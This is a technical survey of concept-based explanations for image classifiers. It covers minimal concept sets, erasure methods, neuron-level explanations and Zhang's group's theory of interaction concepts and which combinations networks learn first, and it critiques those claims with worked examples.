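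The absence of a concept can also be a necessary or sufficient condition for a whole class. Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili (2021), in *Cause and Effect*, call a concept "negative necessary" if the network never assigns an input with that concept to the class, and "negative sufficient" if it assigns every input without the concept to the class. Both conditions are much stronger than encoded absence. A spaniel snout might lower the setter score in every image and still fail both tests, because some dogs with the snout have enough other setter features to be classified as setters, and many inputs without the snout are classified as something else.

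Some models represent negation explicitly, so nobody has to discover it after training. In *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (Perreault, Inoue and colleagues, 2025), a unit that represents AND has a weight between −1 and 1 for each concept. A positive weight is the probability that the concept must be present, and the size of a negative weight is the probability that it must be absent. For "ball that is not green", the weights might be 1 for "ball" and −0.9 for "green". If we ignore the model's allowance for unobserved facts, a red ball gets a probability of 1 and a green ball gets 1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The weights have a clear meaning, but these networks work on tables of features, so for photographs something else would first have to detect the balls and the colours.

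*A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024) argues that prototype networks, which classify images by comparing them with learned examples, should use negation too. Suppose classes A and B each have four features of their own, and a fifth feature occurs only in A. If only presence counts, A has five pieces of evidence and B has four, so hiding one feature removes a quarter of B's evidence but only a fifth of A's. If the absence of the fifth feature counts as evidence for B, both classes have five pieces.

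A model that counts absent concepts as evidence may rely too much on elimination. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) raises this concern about a network by Singh and Yow, which gives equal weight to whether an image matches a class and whether it fails to match the others. Such a network may have strong evidence that an image is not A, B or C and only weak evidence that it is D, yet still classify it as D mainly because of what is missing. A photograph of a teapot lacks the features of every dog breed, so if absence counted for enough, each breed would get considerable support from the missing features of the others.

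## Smallest sets of concepts that keep or change a prediction

A list of contributions does not show which concepts were sufficient or necessary for a prediction, because that also depends on how far ahead the winning class was. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "Irish setter", with "cocker spaniel" as the only serious rival. Before any concepts are counted, the spaniel's bias puts it 2.5 points ahead. The red coat raises the setter's score by 3 relative to the spaniel's, the long legs by 2 and the deep chest by 1, so the setter wins by 3.5. The coat alone is sufficient, since 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. But it isn't necessary, because the legs and chest together would also put the setter 0.5 ahead.

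If the spaniel started 4.5 points ahead, the three contributions would be the same, but the setter would need both the coat and the legs to overtake it. If the spaniel started 0.5 points ahead, any one of the three would be enough.

Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets of concepts. An abductive explanation is a smallest set that keeps the prediction when the explainer retains it and erases the other concepts. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the prediction. "Smallest" means that no concept can be left out, so an image can have several such sets of different sizes. The original example gives these leads:

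| Concepts kept | Setter's lead |
|---|---|
| Coat, legs, chest | 3.5 |
| Coat, legs | 2.5 |
| Coat, chest | 1.5 |
| Coat | 0.5 |
| Legs, chest | 0.5 |
| Legs | −0.5 |
| Chest | −1.5 |
| None | −2.5 |

The abductive sets are {coat} and {legs, chest}. The contrastive sets are {coat, legs} and {coat, chest}, since erasing either one changes the prediction from "setter" to something else. Every abductive set shares a concept with every contrastive set. If two such sets had no concept in common, erasing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would have to both change and stay the same. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The abductive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and the contrastive sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive sets.

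### Finding and erasing concepts

Canizales and colleagues get concept directions without collecting example images. They put each concept's name into dozens of short captions and average the vectors that CLIP produces for them. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions, so they subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average text vector from each text vector. A negative concept score then means that the image's vector points away from the concept. They start with about 13,000 common caption words and keep the 150 to 300 with the strongest scores, positive or negative, for the model they are explaining.

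CLIP's directions don't apply to the classifier's activations, so a linear map learned from training images converts the activations into CLIP's space, and another converts them back. The explainer erases a concept before converting the activations back, then runs the classifier's head on the result.

The paper compares three ways of erasing. Its own method, Ortho, makes the smallest change that sets the erased concepts to zero and preserves the rest:

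r = z − C G⁺(Cᵀz − t), with G = CᵀC.

Here z is the image's list, r is the list after erasure, the columns of C are the concept directions, and t holds the desired value for each concept. G⁺ is a generalised inverse, which allows for overlap between the directions. For example, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the list (1, 1) has products of 1 and 1.4. Erasing the first concept gives (0, 1.75), which keeps the second product at 1.4 by raising the second number by 75%. The second concept's score still falls from 0.99 to 0.8 because it is a cosine.

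SpLiCE, an earlier method, rewrites the image's list as a sum of a few concept directions and drops the directions for the concepts being erased. It also loses whatever the directions don't cover. In VGG19 this loss often changed the prediction before the researchers had erased anything, so they didn't use SpLiCE there. LEACE, the third method, uses a sample of images to find the smallest change after which no linear classifier can detect the concept. It needs a new calculation for each combination of concepts, and it almost never found an abductive set within the ten-hour limit.

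Erasure also had side effects. The researchers trained separate linear models to measure concepts and applied them after converting the activations back from CLIP's form. On pictures with wheels and no ears, erasing "wheels" lowered the wheel measure only from 0.92 to 0.79. Erasing "ears", which were absent, lowered it to 0.84, more than half as large a drop. In VGG19, converting the activations to CLIP's form and back cut the measure for horns from 0.99 to 0.44 on its own, and erasing horns as well lowered it to 0.28. The paper counts an erasure as successful if the measure falls at all. If erasing "wheels" changes a prediction, something other than the loss of wheels may therefore be the reason.

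### The search and its shortcut

The simplest of the three search algorithms tries every single concept and then every pair. Another, XpEnum, uses the hitting-set relation. In the setter example, it first erases every concept, and the classifier no longer predicts setter. It then shrinks the erased set one concept at a time for as long as the prediction still changes, which might leave {coat, chest}. Any abductive set must contain at least one of these two. Keeping only the coat preserves the prediction, so {coat} is abductive. Keeping only the chest does not, which gives the contrastive set {coat, legs}. An abductive set without the coat must therefore contain both the legs and the chest. Keeping those two preserves the prediction, and no candidates remain. The last algorithm, XpSatEnum, tests the sets found for some images on similar images.

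Strictly, an abductive set must keep the prediction whichever of the other concepts the explainer erases. Checking this for a set of ten out of 300 concepts would mean testing 2²⁹⁰ combinations, so all three algorithms erase all the other concepts at once and run the head once. This shortcut is valid if the head is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class.

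A concept that counts against the predicted class breaks this assumption. Suppose the setter also has a spaniel-like snout, which lowers its lead by 1, so that it wins by 2.5 with every concept present. Erasing everything but the coat leaves a lead of 0.5, so the shortcut accepts {coat}. But restoring the snout makes the lead −0.5, so the coat alone does not guarantee the prediction. {Legs, chest} fails in the same way, and the true abductive sets are {coat, legs} and {coat, chest}. The hitting-set relation also fails, because erasing the coat alone now changes the prediction, yet the shortcut still accepts {legs, chest}, which doesn't contain the coat.

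Canizales and colleagues prove that the shortcut gives the right definition of a contrastive set even without monotonicity, because if erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is already a smaller contrastive set. They conclude that violations of monotonicity can't affect the algorithms' contrastive results, but they can affect XpEnum's. Suppose the search starts with all four concepts erased and tries to restore the chest, the legs, the snout and the coat in that order. Restoring the legs while the snout is still erased changes the prediction back to setter, so erasing the legs seems necessary. The search ends with {coat, legs}, although erasing the coat alone is enough to change the prediction.

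The researchers also tested monotonicity by taking the most widely applicable abductive sets and restoring up to ten random concepts. For cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, the prediction stayed the same in 72% of checks. The figure ranged from 52.5%, for rivers that ResNet18 mistook for crops, to 99.1%, for lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture. The researchers say the property holds in the great majority of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 52.5% result for rivers.

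### What the sets contained

The experiments used RIVAL-10, which has ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite images of ten kinds of land. Each explanation covered a group of images that a model treated alike, such as all the cars it classified correctly. There were far too many sets to read, with one search finding an average of 548 abductive and 1,602 contrastive sets per image for ResNet18's cars. But a few sets recurred, and in each of the four main groups, five or fewer covered every image under at least one erasure method.

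Keeping the concept "taxi" was enough to preserve the prediction "car" in 86% of those images, and keeping "flight" was enough in 88%. The score for "flight" was negative, so this set resembles an encoded absence. A negative score for "flight" supports "car" in a collection that also contains planes.

Whether a concept was necessary depended heavily on the erasure method. With LEACE, erasing "civic" changed the prediction for 88% of the cars. With Ortho, the most common contrastive set had six concepts and applied to only 19% of them.

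Some concept names made no sense. For fields of annual crops, keeping "modest" was enough to preserve VGG19's prediction in 96% of images, and keeping "jacket" was enough in 88%. The researchers suspect that the linear maps, which work worst for VGG19, caused this. A set can evidently recur across a whole class even if its label doesn't describe anything in the images. Some of the high percentages also rest on very few images. Every published figure for deer that VGG19 mistook for cars is a multiple of 20%, which suggests there were about five such images.

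Canizales and colleagues also tried removing the concepts from the photographs themselves. They used an image generator to take the sea and freight out of pictures of ships, for example, and made similar edits for deer, cars and frogs. The models still gave 96% of the edited images their original class, and the concept scores stayed positive. The researchers infer that the encoders fill in concepts from context, though the direction named "sea" may partly represent ships. Either way, a contrastive set predicts the effect of erasing a direction but is a poor guide to the effect of removing the thing itself from the picture.

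### Sets of neurons

The search doesn't need monotonicity if it works on the inputs to a linear head. Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, look for a minimal set S of neurons that guarantees the prediction even if every other neuron takes any value between 0 and 1. For each rival class k, they compute the worst possible lead:

Γ_k(S) = δ_k + Σ_{q in S} x_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q),

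where x_q is the activation of neuron q, Δ_q is its weight for the predicted class minus its weight for the rival, and δ_k is the difference between the biases. S is sufficient if this is positive for every rival.

If we treat the setter's features as neurons and this dog has no spaniel snout, fixing only the coat gives a worst-case score of −2.5 + 3 − 1 = −0.5, because the snout could still appear. Fixing the snout's absence as well raises the score to 0.5, so the absence is part of a sufficient set. Erasing concepts by setting them to zero cannot reveal this, because the snout is already at 0. Fixing another neuron never lowers the worst-case score, so dropping neurons one at a time reliably reaches a minimal set.

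The guarantee requires bounded activations, which most image networks don't have, so Hoarau and colleagues built a network that has them. It classifies images of cats, dogs and birds, and its relevant layer has 512 neurons. The smallest sets they found averaged 354 neurons, and a search about 50 times faster found sets averaging 372. The sets may be this large partly because the guarantee covers combinations of activations that no photograph would produce. The neurons have no names, and the user instead sees a heat map of where they respond. The guarantee applies to the neurons' values, not to the highlighted pixels.

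*VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gets much smaller sets by requiring only that the predicted class win when all neurons outside the set are zero. The method starts from the biases and adds neurons in order of their contribution to that class, stopping once it wins. On ImageNet, the median set had one neuron in ResNet-50, three in a vision transformer, and four and seven in two other networks. These sets needn't be minimal, because a neuron can be added first and kept even if it raises a rival class's score as much as the predicted class's.

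VisionLogic then turns each selected neuron into a predicate, a statement that is either true or false of an image. The predicate is true when the neuron's activation reaches a threshold. For each class, this threshold is the lowest activation the neuron had in the training images where the method selected it, or the highest if the activations are negative. A predicate is often true of an image without being part of the explanation. One predicate in the vision transformer was true of 78% of a class's images, but the method selected its neuron in only 10%.

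Geng and colleagues try to find what a predicate responds to by blurring parts of the image until the predicate becomes false, using a heat map for that neuron to choose where to blur. They then look for patterns across images. One predicate picked out both fox ears and church tops, perhaps because both are triangular. In ResNet-50, this guided blurring succeeded for 90% of predicates, but blurring randomly placed boxes of about the same area succeeded for 81%. The guided regions were smaller but still covered a median of 46% of the image, so a person could easily choose the wrong name for a predicate.

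### Why one class and not another

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, contrast two classes by training a linear classifier to separate activations that support class A from those that support class B. They keep the activations on A's side, give more weight to those further from the boundary, and factorise them into six concepts, which they show as image crops. They do not look for minimal sets of concepts.

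One example is a ResNet50 that distinguishes Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies. Separate explanations of the two breeds showed nearly identical noses, eyes and ears. The concepts that set malamutes apart from huskies included grass, dog feet on grass and what looked like the tops of human heads. To test the last of these, the researchers pasted a person into 60 images that the model had classified as huskies. The average probability of "husky" fell from 0.377 to 0.265, and that of "malamute" rose from 0.203 to 0.265. With a black shape in the same place instead, the averages were 0.342 and 0.189, so the effect didn't come only from covering part of the dog. However, the person came from an image classified as a malamute, so the pasted piece may have contained other malamute cues.

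Moving activations along the direction between two classes changes a prediction less reliably. Herdt and Otero Baguer moved activations from class B towards class A, trying ten distances and keeping the best. The prediction switched to A, with an average probability of at least 0.1, for 34% of class pairs in an ordinary ResNet50 and 80% in the version they used for the dogs, which was trained to resist adversarial changes. Distractors may partly explain the failures, since the direction comes from a linear classifier's weights.

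They also tested whether six crops were enough to make the model predict a given class. They took the crops from images that the model had assigned to other classes and joined them into one picture. For example, the model predicted "basketball" for crops from images labelled as a balloon, a racket, volleyballs, a wooden spoon and a rugby ball. This worked for 71% of ImageNet classes in the ordinary ResNet50 when the crops came from its last convolutional layer, but for only 14% in the network and layer used for the dogs. In a version of the test that allowed crops from malamute images, the malamute explanation failed, with a probability of 0.14 for "malamute", but the crops from the contrast with huskies reached 0.50.

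### Whether short explanations help readers

A short list is easier to check against a picture. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants recognised fewer of the concepts on longer lists and spent more time on them, with a median of 17 seconds per image for 8 concepts and 46 seconds for 32. When offered lists of 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64, even though longer lists matched the model more often.

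The case for short lists is much weaker if the aim is to help people predict the model's answer. Participants ticked the concepts they saw in an image, and the interface added up the scores of four possible classes. The highest-scoring class matched the model's answer 65% of the time with 8 concepts, 63% with 16 and 64% with 32. People who saw example images instead of concepts guessed correctly 60% of the time and needed only 12 seconds. These differences in accuracy are small compared with the standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. The study used only images for which correct ticks would have given the model's answer, so the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

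Geng and colleagues tested VisionLogic on 465 people, who studied images with the model's answers and an explanation, then predicted its answers on new images without one. VisionLogic users' accuracy was 1.25 times that of people who had seen no explanations for huskies and wolves, 1.10 times for otters and beavers, and 0.98 times for two kinds of fox. The corresponding ratios were 1.01, 0.96 and 0.93 for ACE, the clustering method, and 0.89, 1.00 and 0.92 for CRAFT, the factorisation method. VisionLogic's advantage was statistically significant only for huskies and wolves, where its users reached 91% accuracy in the last session, compared with 70% for people without explanations. For otters and beavers, people without explanations already scored between 84% and 92%, which left little room to improve.

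Participants saw boxes drawn on the images, with no concept names or logical rules, and the explanations from ACE and CRAFT also appeared as boxes. This shared format makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the comparison doesn't test whether smaller sets of concepts help, because the methods differed in which regions they boxed as well as in how many concepts they used.

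## The argument that stable combinations of input parts are easier to learn

In the Irish setter examples, each concept changes the class score by the same amount regardless of what else is in the picture. Many networks also respond to combinations. For example, eyes and a mouth may raise the score for "face" much more together than they do separately. A list of separate contributions leaves out this difference, while an interaction concept attributes it to the combination. Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has used interaction concepts to build a theory of what networks learn, which includes an argument that stable combinations are easier to learn than unstable ones.

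### The effect of a combination

To measure interactions, an explainer divides the input into n parts, such as patches of an image, and masks some of them by replacing them with a neutral value, the baseline. Let v(x_T) be the network's output when only the parts in the set T remain visible. The effect of a set S is its Harsanyi dividend, which comes from a 1963 paper on bargaining by John Harsanyi:

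I(S) = Σ_{T ⊆ S} (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(x_T).

The formula starts with the output for S, subtracts the outputs for all subsets with one part fewer, adds those for subsets with two parts fewer, and so on down to the empty set.

Suppose the output is 0 with everything masked, 1 with only the eyes visible, 1 with only the mouth visible, and 5 with both visible. The eyes and the mouth each have an effect of 1 on their own. Their joint effect is 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3, and the three effects add up to 5, the output for the whole face. The combination has order 2 because it has two parts.

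*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) connects these effects to Shapley values, which split each joint effect equally among its parts. The eyes and the mouth would each get 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, which doesn't show that more than half of the output depends on both being present.

The output v can be the class score, but most of these studies use the log odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. The log odds also depend on the scores of the other classes.

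The formula turns any 2^n outputs into 2^n effects that add up to the output whichever parts are visible, so the fact that they add up is not evidence about the network. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the effects could therefore be "a mathematical game without clear meanings". They argue that the effects should be called concepts only if a few of them account for the output and the same few recur in other images and other networks.

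### Masking as a definition of absence

In this theory, a part is absent when the baseline has replaced it. Masking only removes parts that are present, so it can't reveal an encoded absence, such as when the lack of a spaniel's snout supports "Irish setter". But it can show that a combination of parts counts against a class. For example, Li and Zhang found that the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually lowered the score for "motorbike" in 3D scans of motorbikes.

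The effects also depend on the baseline. Suppose a network multiplies two input values, and both are 2. With a baseline of 0, the output is 4 when both parts are visible and 0 otherwise, so the joint effect is 4 and neither part has an effect alone. With a baseline of 1, the output is 1 with both parts masked, 2 with only one visible and 4 with both visible. Each part now has an effect of 1, and the joint effect falls to 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

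There is no standard baseline. Li and Zhang used the average value for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for 3D scans. Later work on language models uses a special mask token. An explanation that attributes an effect to a combination is incomplete unless it specifies the baseline.

### How few interactions are enough

Li and Zhang count an interaction as noticeable if its effect exceeds 5% of the largest effect in the same input. They found about 20 to 80 noticeable interactions per input in networks that process images, tables and 3D scans. For comparison, an input with ten parts has 1,024 possible combinations. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that 80% to 95% of the effects were almost zero.

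Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) report the newest and broadest test in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*. They added OR interactions, which have an effect when at least one of their parts is visible, to the AND interactions described so far. This doubles the number of possible effects to 2,048 for ten parts. Across image networks, language models with up to 14 billion parameters and a network for 3D scans, the average number of noticeable effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 and didn't depend much on model size. The 100 strongest effects reproduced the outputs for all masked versions of an input almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997.

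Some of this sparsity comes from the method. As Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, an optimiser divides each output between AND and OR effects to minimise the total size of the effects. It can also treat part of each output as noise, up to 2% of the difference between the outputs for the complete and the fully masked input. This favours short explanations, but it could hardly make 100 effects reproduce 1,024 unrelated outputs so closely.

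Some functions have no short explanation of this kind. One example is a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of features are on, and 0 otherwise. If masking turns a feature off, each single feature has an effect of 1, each pair has −2, and each group of three has 4. The size keeps doubling with each added feature, so every combination has an effect. Finding only a few dozen noticeable effects in a trained network therefore tells us something about that network.

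Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) prove in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* that sparsity follows from three conditions. The model has no interactions above a certain order, its average output rises as more parts become visible, and that average does not collapse when many parts are masked. Under these conditions, the number of noticeable interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, instead of doubling with every added part. The odd-number model violates the second condition because its output alternates between 0 and 1 as features appear.

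Ren, Gao and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task rather than the network's architecture. A network that recognises partly hidden objects must give sensible answers when some parts are missing. But their first condition assumes that very complex combinations have no effect, so their proof is not evidence that training avoids them. Zhang and colleagues replace the three conditions with two, that the average output rises as parts become visible and that it does so smoothly. Their bound on the number of interactions also depends on how far positive and negative effects cancel out, which they measured in trained networks but did not derive.

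### The same interactions in other images and networks

To test whether interactions recur, Li and Zhang compiled a dictionary of the combinations that were most often noticeable in images of one class. They measured what share of each image's noticeable combinations the dictionary covered. Dictionaries of 30 to 100 combinations usually covered more than 60% to 80%. In the 2026 experiments, a dictionary of 100 covered 83.0% for photographs of people wearing glasses and 68.7% for 3D scans of motorbikes. Each input had nine parts, which gives about 1,000 possible AND and OR interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover only about a tenth.

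These results depend on the parts being comparable across images. People had marked the same parts in every face, such as the left eye, nose and chin, and in every motorbike, such as the seat, light and wheels. "Left eye and nose" therefore meant the same thing in each face. Li and Zhang report that interactions also recur without such marking, but their main results reflect both what the network learned and the parts that people marked.

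Different networks trained for the same task also shared many interactions. Li and Zhang checked how many of the noticeable combinations in one network were also noticeable in another. The share rose from about 50% to 95% as they raised the threshold for the first network from 5% to 30% of its largest effect. For random sets of the same size, it was usually below 5%. Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency in two pairs of language models, where combinations of one or two parts were the most widely shared.

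Within a class, the effects were also fairly consistent in sign. Li and Zhang's measure of this consistency, β, averaged more than 0.8 on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

Li and Zhang also found cases where this pattern fails. When they gave some training examples random labels, the dictionaries covered less and the signs became less consistent, presumably because the network had to memorise the mislabelled examples one by one. Adding noise to the training inputs had the same effect. They ran both experiments on a small network that locates a phone from wifi signal strengths, so the results show only that such failures can happen.

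In the third case, the networks could take a shortcut. The task was to tell birds from patches of background, and Li and Zhang coloured all the birds blue and all the background red. Three image networks reached 100% accuracy, but combinations of several patches had little influence on their outputs. This lack of interactions reflects the networks' reliance on colour, which they could detect from a single patch without learning how the parts of a bird fit together.

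### From noise to learning difficulty

In *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) argue that combinations of many parts are harder to learn because their effects are less stable. They reason that noise disturbs large combinations more than small ones, so the effects of large combinations vary more within a class, and that a learner gives less weight to a feature that varies.

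For the noise step, they write the effect of a combination as a series of products. The simplest product has one factor for each part, equal to 1 when the part is intact and 0 when it is masked. Let t be the distance that masking moves a part's value, and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each part. Each factor then has a mean of 1 and a variance of (s/t)², so its average square is 1 + (s/t)². For independent factors the average squares multiply, and subtracting the square of the mean gives

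variance = (1 + (s/t)²)^|S| − 1.

If the noise is half the masking distance, the variance is 1.25² − 1 = 0.56 for a conjunction of two parts and 1.25¹⁰ − 1 = 8.3 for a conjunction of ten, because each part can introduce an error and the errors multiply.

The formula covers only the simplest product. The other products contain higher powers of the factors, with weights that Liu and colleagues describe as "usually chaotic". They assume, plausibly but without proof, that the complete effect behaves in roughly the same way.

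A more serious difficulty is that photographs of one class differ through changes such as rotation and deformation, which affect many parts at once. Liu and colleagues use independent Gaussian noise as a rough substitute for these changes. Suppose a change in lighting shifts two patches by the same amount, again with a standard deviation of half the masking distance. If both patches are brighter than their baselines, the two factors rise and fall together, and the variance of their product is 1.13, twice the value for independent noise. If one patch is brighter than its baseline and the other darker, the changes largely cancel and the variance is only 0.13. Two combinations of the same order can therefore differ ninefold in stability, depending on how their parts vary together.

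Order is also a poor guide to what the members of a class have in common. Nearly every photograph of a face shows two eyes, a nose and a mouth, while the colour of one patch in the corner can be anything. The corner patch has the lower order but is much less stable across the class.

### Learning as linear regression

The last step of the argument turns learning into a regression problem. Liu and colleagues treat the network's output as a weighted sum, w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where f_i measures how strongly concept i is triggered in an image and w_i is the weight the network learns for it. The features vary independently, and the weights minimise

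½ · average of (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … − y*)²,

where y* is the correct output. The best weights satisfy

|w_i| ∝ |mean of f_i| / variance of f_i.

If two concepts each have a mean of 1 and their variances are those from the noise example, 0.56 and 8.3, the more stable concept gets about 15 times as much weight. Liu and colleagues read a small weight as a sign that the concept is hard to learn.

But y* is the same number for every training image, so the regression has only one class. A concept gets more weight for being constant, whether or not it distinguishes this class from another. Suppose fur has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01 in photographs of dogs, while floppy ears have a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25. The formula gives fur 25 times the weight of floppy ears. If cats are just as furry and never have floppy ears, fur is useless for telling dogs from cats.

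Adding a bias, as most classifiers have, makes the problem plainer. The bias alone can then produce y* for every image, and the best weight for every concept is zero. A fairer version would include both classes. With equally common classes, independent features of equal variance in each class, and a bias, the best weights satisfy

|w_i| ∝ |difference between the class means of f_i| / variance of f_i within a class.

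Fur now gets no weight. Stability still increases a concept's weight, because the variance is in the denominator, but only if the concept's average differs between the classes.

The original formula doesn't support the claim about absent concepts either. Liu and colleagues state that a concept is easy to learn if it is consistently present or consistently absent in a class. But if absence is recorded as 0, a concept absent from every member of the class has a mean of 0, so the formula gives it no weight however stable it is. The two-class version can give it a large weight if the other class has the concept. Its weight therefore depends on how absence is coded and which class is used for comparison, as does the contribution of a missing spaniel snout.

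A large final weight also does not mean that the network learns the concept early. If gradient descent starts from weights of zero, the first update to each weight is proportional to y* times the mean of the feature. The weights of two concepts with the same mean therefore start changing at the same rate, whatever their variances. The regression explains why a learner might end up relying less on an unstable concept, but showing which concepts are learned first requires evidence from training.

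### Watching networks learn

Liu and colleagues looked for that evidence in eight networks. Six classified small photographs, three using CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and three using the more varied Tiny-ImageNet. The other two used tables, one of census records and one of features from television news. They trained each network for 200 passes through its data and measured its interactions during training.

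Computation limits how many patches such an experiment can cover, because each added patch doubles the number of masked versions. Liu and colleagues divided each image into 64 patches, which would require 2^64 versions, or about 18 quintillion. They therefore chose 12 patches at random, which requires 4,096 versions, and kept the other 52 masked throughout. Even the least masked version was missing about four fifths of the image, so the measured interactions may not be the ones the network uses on an ordinary photograph.

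With slight noise added to the inputs, the variance of the effects grew roughly exponentially with the order, and it also grew relative to the size of the effects. These results don't confirm the formula, which predicts nearly linear growth at this noise level. The noise in the image experiments had a standard deviation of 0.02 and the masking distance was 2, so s/t was 0.01. The formula then gives a variance of 0.0002 for two parts and 0.0010 for ten, a fivefold increase for five times as many parts.

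Something else must cause most of the exponential growth. It could be the more complicated products that the formula leaves out, or the Harsanyi dividend itself. Ren, Zhang and colleagues prove that if every output contains independent noise with variance σ², the effect of a combination S has a noise variance of 2^|S| σ², because the dividend adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs. The variance is 4σ² for two parts and 1,024σ² for ten. Outputs for overlapping sets of patches won't have fully independent noise, but the result shows that high-order effects can look unstable simply because of how they are calculated.

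Liu and colleagues also compared images of the same class. For each combination of patches, they divided the size of its average effect by the effect's standard deviation across images. Combinations of few patches had more consistent effects throughout training. This comparison is closer to a test of the argument, but the patches came from a fixed grid rather than from marked parts of the object. The same position could show a wing in one photograph and sky in another, which makes larger combinations of positions less consistent.

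The final experiment tested which combinations the network learns first by comparing their effects at each stage of training with those in the finished network. For effects of the same sign, the similarity is the sum of the smaller value from each pair divided by the sum of the larger ones. If two effects are 2 and 1 at one stage and 4 and 1 in the finished network, the similarity is (2 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. The effects of combinations with few parts usually approached their final values sooner. Noise in the calculation would produce some of the same pattern, since it lowers the similarity most for combinations of many parts, but the trend appeared with both images and tables.

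Stability is best supported in the sense that the effect of a small combination changes little when noise is added to a single input. There is weaker evidence that the effect is similar across a class. None of the experiments measures how many members of a class contain a given concept, so they don't show that networks are more likely to learn concepts present in nearly all or nearly none of a class.

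Zhang's group did all the work on interactions described here, and also chose the definition, the baselines and the tests. A 2021 post on the research blog Windows on Theory, *What do deep networks learn and when do they learn it*, supports the broader conclusion from outside the group. It describes a tendency of deep networks to learn simple features first, as long as those features are predictive. This account doesn't rely on stability under noise, and the one-class regression lacks its condition that features be predictive.

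### Simple for a network and simple for a person

Liu and colleagues state that their units do not match human concepts. A person recognises a large ball as easily as a small one, but a network that has to check whether every pixel in the ball has the same colour must combine far more pixels for the large ball. By their measure, the large ball is therefore the more complex concept.

The order also depends on how the researcher divides the image. A ball that fits inside one patch has order 1. If the researcher cuts that patch into four, the same ball may have order 4, although the network hasn't changed. In the marked photographs of faces, an eye is a single part however many pixels it covers. "Simple concepts are easier to learn" therefore means that, for a given division of the input, combinations of few parts are easier to learn. It doesn't follow that a network will learn "red coat" before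 "long snout", because neither has a fixed order.

### Two phases of training

Later work found that training has two phases, rather than moving steadily from simple to complex combinations. Ren, Zhang and colleagues tracked networks for images, text and 3D scans from random starting weights. Before training, medium-sized combinations of input parts had most of the total effect. In the first phase, these and the larger combinations weakened while small ones grew stronger. In the second, the networks gradually added larger and larger combinations.

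The starting pattern arises largely because there are more possible combinations of middle order. Ten parts form 252 different combinations of five but only ten of one, so random effects add up to the most in the middle. This also explains an apparent conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who found a larger number of noticeable combinations of middle order than of low order in trained networks. There are so many possible middle-order combinations that more of them can be noticeable even if each one is less likely to matter.

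The gap between the error on training examples and the error on new ones widened as the second phase began, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Ren, Zhang and colleagues suggest tracking the order of interactions for each training example, so that a developer could stop training or remove examples when the network starts to memorise them.

Their mathematical account improves on the earlier regression by using the finished network's output for every masked version of an input as the target, instead of one constant. They treat unfinished training as regression with noisy features, where the noise variance for a combination T is 2^|T| σ². A large σ² suppresses high-order combinations almost completely. As σ² falls, those combinations recover, which reproduces the second phase.

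The model's curves match the measured ones well, but this test is less demanding than it sounds because the model takes the finished network's interactions as given and the researchers chose σ² at each stage to give the best match. Much of the match comes from the assumption that noise falls steadily during training and from the factor 2^|T|, which is part of the definition of the dividend. The account of the first phase is only a sketch, in which training removes the random starting effects and settles on the solution for high noise.

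### Which interactions carry over to new examples

Small combinations, which a network may learn first, also appear to work better on new examples. Zhou and colleagues compared the average effects of combinations in training and test images of the same class, and found a closer match for small combinations than for large ones. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on the test set, and counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also noticeable in the second. By this measure, more than 70% of the total effect of single parts was generalisable, compared with only 32.75% for combinations of six parts.

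The same test gave 42.7% for effects that raised the output and 31.6% for those that lowered it. Evidence against a class apparently carries over less well than evidence for it, though it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference is due to order.

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, propose that the strength of generalisable interactions declines with order, while the strength of non-generalisable ones peaks at middle orders. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of trained networks and, separately, made small changes to images to mislead the networks. In both cases, the interactions that appeared were mostly of middle order, and their strength at each order followed the number of possible combinations of that size. Interactions that emerged during overfitting had a similar distribution.

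This supports the idea that noise and overfitting produce similar patterns, but almost any unstructured disturbance would produce a peak in the middle. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues also caution that they describe only a general trend and can't tell whether a particular interaction will generalise. The coloured patches in the skin-cancer experiment are a clear exception to the trend. Each patch was a single object that the network learned easily, but the patches became misleading when they were moved to the malignant images.

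## Other evidence on which concepts networks learn first

Consistency within a class does not alone determine what a network learns. Several researchers have tested this on artificial data, where they can set exactly how often each feature matches the class. Two features that indicate the class equally well often have unequal influence on the network, and a more reliable feature often has no more influence than a less reliable one.

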